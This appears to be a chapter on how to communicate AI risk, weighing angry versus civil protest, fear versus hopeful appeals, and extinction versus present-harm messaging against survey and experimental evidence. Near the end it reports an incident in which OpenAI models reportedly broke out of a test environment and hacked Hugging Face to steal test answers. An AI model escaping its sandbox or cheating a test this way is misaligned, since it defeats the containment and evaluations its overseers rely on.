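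The chapter also cites the poet Audre Lorde, who urged people to listen to what an angry person says at least as hard as they defend themselves against how the person says it. The political theorist Maxime Lepoutre adds that angry speech can expose injustices other people have missed or misunderstood.

AIDS activists in ACT UP turned to disruption partly because they had little access to the people making decisions. A protester outside an AI company's office may be in the same position, but Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies and has signed a public warning about the technology, hardly is. People with that much access have a weak case when they complain that calls for civility silence them. ACT UP was rude and many people now regard it as a success, but a single case cannot show how it would have fared with gentler methods.

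In *Can We Talk?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2022) explains why angry moral appeals often fail. She distinguishes first-order moral claims, which call on people to do something, such as prevent a harm, from second-order claims, which judge what kind of people they are. Anderson argues that when groups compete for status, they hear first-order claims as second-order ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, "wear a mask" was a request to slow the spread of a disease, but many Trump supporters heard "we are better than you", so they defended their standing and ignored the disease.

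The same thing could easily happen with AI. "Test this model before you release it" is a first-order claim. An engineer who has spent a year on the model may hear "you are reckless" and answer that the critics are hypocrites who use chatbots every day. Even if the critics are hypocrites, that has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

Anderson accepts that blaming and shaming are sometimes justified, but opposes harassment, including insults, threats and public shaming out of all proportion to the offence. Anderson's argument is partly practical, holding that people distrust those who hold them in contempt and won't accept facts from someone they distrust. Anderson draws on political examples, not experiments, but the claim about distrust fits the finding that viewers trusted an aggressive debater less.

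Anderson's position is compatible with the defence of fitting anger, because someone can be right to be angry at a company and still be wrong to abuse its employees. The two conflict when the wrong is what particular people knowingly did, since leaving out the judgement of those people changes the claim. The most a campaigner can do then is put the demand first and keep the judgement to what the evidence supports.

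### Anger among people worried about AI

Some people who fear AI think their side is not angry enough. They argue that despair makes people passive while outrage unites them in resistance, so a movement whose members suppress their anger will be left with despair. Others reply that anger makes people more tribal and impairs their judgement, and that a group trying to work out what is true should put accuracy ahead of motivation.

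Psychological research partly supports the first camp, since angry people feel more able to change things. But in research that Lerner and Tiedens review, people became angrier at a rival group, and more eager to act against it, when they thought their own group was strong. A message that AI companies are both wicked and unstoppable may therefore frighten people more than it angers them. Campaigners who want angry supporters would have to show them a way to win.

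A different complaint is that calm warnings sound insincere. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, says Evan Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans reads like "a fun little factoid". Another example is a long, heavily qualified post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a chance of about 20% that within a year AI would leave readers dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg accepts that both mean what they say, but thinks most people who believed such things would be distraught, so their composure looks strange.

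Wennerberg also offers an innocent explanation: safety researchers see staying calm as part of taking the problem seriously. That is plausible, but it doesn't help with an audience that draws the other conclusion. The remedy is less clear. Wennerberg says nobody could doubt that the protesters of Stop AI believe in the danger, but also that they seem to have been "driven a little bit mad". An onlooker can be certain that a protester is sincere and still not believe the warning. Testing Wennerberg's observation about tone would mean giving people the same warning in a calm, a frightened and an angry voice, then asking separately whether the speaker meant it and whether it was true.

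Hostility also does particular harm in this debate because many potential allies, including Hubinger, work for the companies that protesters are angry at. A protester who treats everyone at those companies as an enemy attacks some of the people who most share the protester's fears. Critics concerned with present harms are also potential allies, at least on slowing the industry down, but relations with them are already poor. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why campaigners against existential risk and opponents of data centres were so disconnected, the audience laughed.

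The protest groups differ mainly in tactics. PauseAI, which was already campaigning in 2023 for a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, does not take part in disruptive civil disobedience. Stop AI does, and police have arrested people from the group for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Its posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

Stop AI and PauseAI seem to fit the pattern of a radical flank and a moderate group, and Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that Stop AI could make PauseAI look more reasonable. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the experiments, because chaining oneself to a gate is much milder than throwing stones at employees' cars. It would also depend on people telling the groups apart, which the label "doomer" makes harder because it covers the protester at the gate, the PauseAI volunteer with a petition and the researcher writing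 careful posts about probabilities. Simpson and colleagues think the effect might be stronger if moderates publicly reject the radical group's methods, so moderates who want to benefit from the contrast have a reason to do so.

Lerner and Tiedens note that anger can bring an urge to hurt its target, but a calmer tone would not remove every risk of violence. A speaker who says, however politely, that named executives are about to kill everyone has made a claim that a few listeners might take as grounds for self-defence. The speaker can fairly reply that a real danger is worth warning about even if someone might misuse the warning. Blaming the speaker for an attack would also require more than showing that the attacker had heard the warning, since many people hear the same words and do nothing violent.

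Speakers can rule out violence in plain terms whenever they name who is responsible, for practical as well as moral reasons. Robb Willer, who worked on both the activist's dilemma and the radical flank experiments, said the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 may have emboldened committed activists but was "utterly ineffective" at persuading the wider public.

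## Do frightening messages about AI persuade better than hopeful ones?

A warning about AI can frighten people without accusing anyone. It can also describe the danger and then reassure readers that people are working to contain it. The forum post *Defeatism as Disempowerment* accepts that fear-based messages take the danger seriously, but urges people to talk about it in ways that encourage collective action.

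Whether frightening or hopeful messages persuade better depends on what they are meant to change. In an experiment that compared them directly, frightening messages did the most to make people see AI as dangerous, but they won no more support for regulation than hopeful ones.

### Three articles about the same danger

Johanna Roniger ran that experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned participants to read one of three articles on AI risk, or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article discussed only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

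Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of those who read no article. Readers of the fearful article were also only a third as likely to give the lowest rating as those who read no article. In the terrorism experiment, too, fear raised people's estimates of the danger. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

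Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles were more in favour than people who had read nothing. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that hopeful messages win more support for regulation than frightening ones, though it suggests that the article that worries people most doesn't necessarily win the most support for a policy.

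Part of the explanation seems to be response efficacy, psychologists' term for the belief that a remedy works. Roniger attributed the hopeful article's performance partly to readers' stronger belief that regulation would be effective and partly to the article's credibility. Feelings of hope do not seem to have been the reason, and people who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more.

People who see a danger may still reject a remedy they expect to fail. Roniger also noted that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but supported regulating it less. Doubt that regulation works could explain this, but so could a general dislike of government.

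The fearful article, however, had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less. One plausible reason is that good news about safety work makes a pause seem less necessary.

The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more inclined to look for information about AI risk, and to start a conversation about it, in the following six months. People who felt more fear or more hope also tended to be more interested, so a campaigner who only wants people to read more could use either.

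Roniger warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. The study also used only one article for each of three emotions, and all three articles were about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that this theme is poorly suited to building a popular movement.

A bigger problem is that the hopeful article told readers about possible remedies, so it differed from the fearful one in content as well as mood. Roniger tried to separate the effects of mood and content by asking people what they had felt, but the experiment had randomly assigned only the articles. People who already feared AI may have felt more afraid while reading and would have supported regulation anyway. A cleaner experiment would use a frightening and a calm account of the danger, each with and without evidence that regulation works.

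### Good news about AI itself

Roniger's hopeful article suggested that people could contain a danger. An article promising that AI will cure diseases is also hopeful, but it gives readers no particular reason to want regulation.

A survey experiment with 3,165 Americans, conducted in May 2024 and published in *Science Communication* in 2025, tested good news of this sort. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length about the harm AI might do in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write. A comparison group read only a short definition of AI.

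The table shows how far each article moved average answers on seven-point scales, relative to the comparison group.

| Question | Article on benefits | Article on harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No detectable change | +0.21 |
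| Trust in science to solve problems | No detectable change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No detectable change | +0.31 |

The article on harms made people much more pessimistic about AI's effects but only slightly more supportive of regulation. This fits the earlier point that a message can affect beliefs more than policy preferences. The article also made people less confident that science solves problems, which safety researchers may not welcome because they are scientists themselves.

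The article about AI's harms seems to have shifted opinion about twice as much as the one about its benefits, but a flaw in the study's design could explain some of that difference. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so this rule removed no one from it. If the more careful readers who remained were already more negative about AI than the comparison group, the harms article would look more persuasive than it was and the benefits article less. For example, if they started out 0.2 points more negative, each article would really have moved their view of AI's effects by 0.6 points. The flaw can't easily explain the difference in views between the two articles' readers, because the 30-second rule applied to both groups.

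The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation, but other good news about AI can. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. A campaigner who wants regulation therefore has reason to distinguish between two hopeful claims, that people can make AI safe and that AI is turning out well.

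The length of a message may matter too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, tested a single sentence of good or bad news. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither, 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, and 55% among those who read a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The full articles in the *Science Communication* experiment had larger effects, although they also gave readers several arguments instead of one.

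### Can one reading or one talk change minds?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied language that describes machines in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks". They gave 718 Americans articles about AI that either used or avoided such language, and it made little or no difference to the readers' views.

That finding would mean little if no text could change people's views in one sitting. Hou and colleagues therefore gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. They asked for their views on AI before and after they read it.

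After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's overall effect on society. The evidence for this shift was very strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. This means the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they had not, but it doesn't measure how large the shift was. People also became less confident that testing can make AI systems safe, with a Bayes factor of 37.

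The packet made people gloomier about AI, but it had no clear effect on whether they thought humans might lose control of it, the worry closest to existential risk.

The result on safety testing is less secure than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so people may have sounded less confident because the later questions were harder to answer optimistically. The other 718 participants answered the same two sets of questions, so comparing their change with the Doomsday group's would have shown how much the change in questions mattered. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers. They used a single question about AI's overall effect on society, so that result doesn't have the same problem.

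Stories of harm can also worry people quickly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one such story. Every story raised concern about AI risks.

A live event can also change views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

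About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their average estimate of existential risk, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which looks like a larger change because the bands are so wide. Of the 89, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but two people are too few to show how experts respond.

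Before the talk, people's estimates were only weakly related to how familiar they were with the subject, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with everyone else. The simplest explanation for their shift is that the arguments were new to them.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The talk might have much less effect on people who would never choose to attend, or might even irritate them.

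There was also no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped to hear, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the talk would look more persuasive than it was. Nobody measured the audience's emotions, so the results can't show whether fear or the arguments changed people's minds.

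### Fear works better with a remedy

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for much longer. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that stresses the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. One example is a warning about tetanus that recommends a vaccine.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the message's advice, so the average person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to that advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

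The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could follow the advice or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore concluded that fear works less well without such an assurance, but rejected the claim that it backfires. They also found no benefit from intense fear over moderate fear, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some researchers still object to fear appeals, arguing that they trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that they can lead people to act on a danger but also to avoid or resist the message. The average effect of fear appeals can hide this avoidance and resistance.

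*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the effect of telling people that a remedy works from the effect of telling them that they can carry it out. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included the assurance that the remedy works and 0.18 when they left it out. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference.

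Most of the comparisons came from studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues had collected, so this is not independent confirmation. Messages that mention a remedy may also be better in other ways. But Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons in which researchers had deliberately varied the assurances within frightening messages, and the messages with assurances did better by 0.79 standard deviations, a large effect. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok were stricter, counting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. They found only six, and in these the effect of a threat also depended on efficacy.

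The AI experiments fit this pattern only in part. Roniger's hopeful article seems to have won support for regulation partly because readers believed regulation would work, much as the health research would predict. The fearful article also won support, though it discussed only the risks, which is consistent with the finding that frightening messages still work when they offer no remedy.

The result for the pause fits less well, since the fearful article did best without offering a solution. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that readers saw the pause in the question as the solution. It is easy to see how a pause would stop dangerous work for six months, but it takes some knowledge or trust to see how a federal agency would prevent a catastrophe.

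Remedies for AI risk also differ from most remedies in health research. A tetanus jab protects the person who has it even if nobody else has one, but one person's support for an AI law protects nobody unless many others agree, legislators pass the law and officials enforce it. Voters may therefore need to believe both that the law would work and that their support counts. Bigsby and Albarracín found that assurances about people's own ability added nothing, but this may not apply to AI laws, because getting a jab is much easier than getting a law passed.

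Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals about environmental or social problems, their closest comparison to AI, had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight. The lower figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and they found no clear difference between topics. Still, the evidence that fear of disease persuades people comes from a very different kind of problem than AI, so fear of AI may not work as well.

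A frightening message may also weaken belief in the remedy. If the Doomsday packet did make readers doubt safety testing, it could have made them both more worried and less hopeful about compulsory tests. Campaigners who want stricter tests may have to explain that existing ones are inadequate. They could then describe what a better test would catch and what would happen to a model that failed it.

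Campaigners should not promise too much, though. A vaccine campaign can cite trials showing that the vaccine works, but no such proof exists that any particular law would keep advanced AI under control. A campaigner can honestly say that compulsory tests would catch some dangerous models, but not that the tests would make everyone safe.

### Minutes after reading

At least four of the AI studies measured opinion almost immediately after people saw the message. Roniger's study and the *Science Communication* study measured it in the same survey that presented the article. Hou and colleagues' participants took 38 minutes on average to complete the whole study, including both surveys. The Harvard audience answered at the end of an event that lasted about an hour. The finding about seeking information over the next six months is also based on what people said they would do, minutes after they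 finished reading.

Health research has a milder form of the same weakness. In about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report the timing, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. Effects were no smaller, on average, in the few samples measured more than two weeks later. But those samples involved different messages and different people, so this doesn't show that the effect on any one person lasts.

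There is even less evidence about whether frightening messages change what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one article recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to have a tetanus jab than people who saw one without.

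Participants in the AI experiments also did not see a rebuttal to the message they read, such as a reply from LeCun to a frightening article or from Soares to one about AI's benefits. Outside an experiment, people hear both sides, often in the same week. The Harvard audience did hear objections, but from a moderator rather than a committed opponent, and Soares was there to answer them.

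## Should campaigners speak of extinction or of present harms?

Some AI researchers object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In the best test so far, such talk did not consistently make the public less worried about present harms, though nobody has run a similar test on journalists, funders or legislators. But extinction is a weak campaign message. When one survey made Americans choose between messages, they found those about jobs and children more compelling than those about extinction. Still, a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs may be misleading people.

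### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study present harms, such as biased software and the exploitation of workers. Like safety researchers, they want to restrain AI companies, but the two groups have quarrelled in public since at least March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a well-known critique of language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors objected to the letter within days.

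Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They traced the letter's fears to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority. They argued that the letter did nothing about data theft, the exploitation of workers or the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

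Others made the same charge more harshly. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused company laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, and accused "AI doomers" of relying on junk science. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and suggested that they helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

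In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price estimated that passengers accept roughly one serious accident per ten million commercial flights, and said that a technology that might kill everyone should meet at least that standard. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore needs to be extremely sure that it is low enough, and Price doubted that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that sure. Price also objected to the attack on scientists' motives, and asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

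Price's argument is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it does not show that doing so takes no time or money away from present harms. A legislator with one afternoon for AI has less time for deepfakes if she spends part of it on loss of control. Price accepted that time and money are limited and recommended working on both problems together, which would save some effort where the remedies overlap.

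Safety researchers, for their part, often complain that the ethics field asks for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what an engineer should change in a model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes this as one of two tensions that keep the fields apart, along with the charge of distraction.

They also measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. About 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with about half if pairing were random.

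That figure may overstate the separation. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent with a calculation that used only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out or assigned each to one field. Yet people who work on both subjects are the most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two sides. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of the fragility therefore comes from the network's reliance on a few prolific authors and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. A better sign of that divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of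 each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Co-authorship can't show whether researchers read each other's work or whether one field takes attention from the other. The two fields published almost equal numbers of papers at these conferences, so safety research has not crowded out ethics research there, though ethics research might have grown faster without it.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

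In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

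Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms as less serious than the control group did. The table shows how far the existential headlines moved average ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of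 tests they ran.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

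The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it.

The only result that supports the distraction charge is the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any such distraction was probably small.

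People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about the same, although nothing could have a larger impact than the end of humanity. Perhaps some doubted that it would happen, and this affected how bad they said it would be.

Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The result supported the safety side's answer to the charge, but it still started a small argument about tone. Hoes announced it on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but called the phrase "beyond obnoxious".

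The experiments have limits. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but that does not make the samples representative in other ways. Participants also gave their ratings after reading a handful of headlines, whereas the complaint is about years of coverage.

A more basic problem is that rating one risk highly doesn't require rating another lower. Someone can give both extinction and job losses ten out of ten, but a newspaper can't lead with both. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings. Their results are therefore weak evidence about journalists, funders and legislators, who have to choose what to leave out.

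Events in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In October, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers. The next month, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work that focused largely on present harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and only one covered issues such as democracy and fairness. The organisers said that other international forums were better suited to present harms. These events don't show what governments and funders would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

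### Which dangers do people find most compelling?

Talk of extinction may be a poor way to win supporters, even if it does no damage to other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of this by staff of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, who want the public to press for AI regulation. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which dangers would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

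The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. This method stops people from rating every message as compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. Most groups ranked it last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

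The result is useful to someone who can use only one slogan, but it shows only an order of preference. A message that ranks last may still persuade people who hear it alone. For example, the fearful article in Roniger's experiment was about catastrophe and still increased support for regulation.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's result in the same way.

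*From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes existential risk's poor showing to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and their lack of any comparable experience. The survey did not test these explanations. The first also fits poorly with the result for weapons of mass destruction, a topic that involves mass death but appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People may be willing to think about mass death if they can picture how it would happen.

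### Why worried people may do nothing

The survey measured what people found compelling, not what they did, and worry often doesn't lead to action. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

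A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two political priorities. About 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI that highly. That is roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 17 of all voters. People who expected AI to end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a political priority.

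The Argument's staff think the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. They compare it with abortion, where polls gave little indication of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Some people who call extinction likely may be expressing general unease about AI rather than a prediction they have thought through. Others may believe it but see nothing a voter could do about it.

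Job losses are easier to picture, but people in focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* rarely connected their own risk with political action. They cared a great deal about AI and work, but many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker may therefore take a warning about AI seriously and enrol on a course without adding to the pressure for a law.

Fear about jobs can also lead people to demand the wrong law, from a safety researcher's point of view. In Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar said that voters' main worry about AI was whether it would devastate their economic future or their children's. He offered a plan to keep Americans in work if AI replaced large numbers of jobs. The plan addresses that worry well, but guaranteeing everyone a job would not prevent a country from building an AI system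 that nobody could control.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* predicts that everyday concerns will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against the larger risks too. This could happen if the same measures address both. A law that makes companies test their models before release could cover both harm to children and loss of control, but a law on redundancy pay would cover neither.

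### One story from the present to the future

Campaigners can speak of both present harms and extinction. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a script that began with present problems and worked up to catastrophe. In these dial tests, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they heard.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most effective story started with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then moved to a recent case of AI misbehaviour, followed by the risks of people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control and of AI itself threatening humanity. It ended with specific remedies, such as government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

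The first version did not persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies build the technology, and only liberals found those warnings fairly convincing.

Between the two rounds, the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, became public. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a group of OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and hacked into the company to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The second script told this story instead of quoting the executives. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect".

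A concrete case could explain the improvement, which would fit the idea that people need to picture a danger. But Engagious also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced a weak line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising. Engagious doesn't name a sponsor, give group sizes or scores, or say whether the same people took part in both rounds. It also doesn't report testing the story in any other order, so beginning with present harms may have made no difference.

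Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed government measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, campaigners who want only those measures may not need to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. That argument would matter more for campaigners seeking a drastic measure, such as a halt to development, which present harms alone would hardly justify.

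Conservatives accepted the specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. Engagious also tested a pro-AI script, but participants did not believe its grand promises about health, food and the economy. A better-written one might have weakened the safety case more.

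### Candour and message discipline

Advice about which dangers to mention first makes some safety researchers uneasy. A speaker whose real fear is extinction, but who leads with jobs because that topic is popular, may mislead listeners about what the speaker believes and wants.

Nate Soares argues that hiding a belief in the danger is bad strategy as well. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, he urges people, especially those who work in policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often". He says listeners pick up on embarrassment, so a speaker who treats the belief as shameful teaches them to do the same. His call for courage is about what people say, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

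Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

The guests had plainly misjudged the official, who already feared extinction, so the story doesn't show that blunt speech converts people who don't already fear it. Soares's other main evidence is the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals; five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that some respected people will endorse a blunt message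 in public, but it is little evidence of how that message affects voters.

The hardest case in the argument is SB 1047, a California bill that Soares describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped to write the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have passed, but Soares thought it was too timid. He asks why its supporters wanted annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die. He thinks politicians noticed the mismatch and took the bill for an attempt by established companies to burden new competitors.

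Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one critic could not see who would have switched to supporting a tougher bill, since the companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill surely would not have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, built openly around the extinction threat. He recalled thinking at the time that it would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation. Someone who wants a law this year could reasonably prefer the bill with the better chance of passing.

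The same critic thought that politicians in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, not because anyone had spoken more bravely. Soares's friend similarly argued that speaking bravely might not have worked in 2023, even though it did in 2025. The dial tests partly support this, since an actual incident seems to have persuaded people whom the executives' warnings had not.

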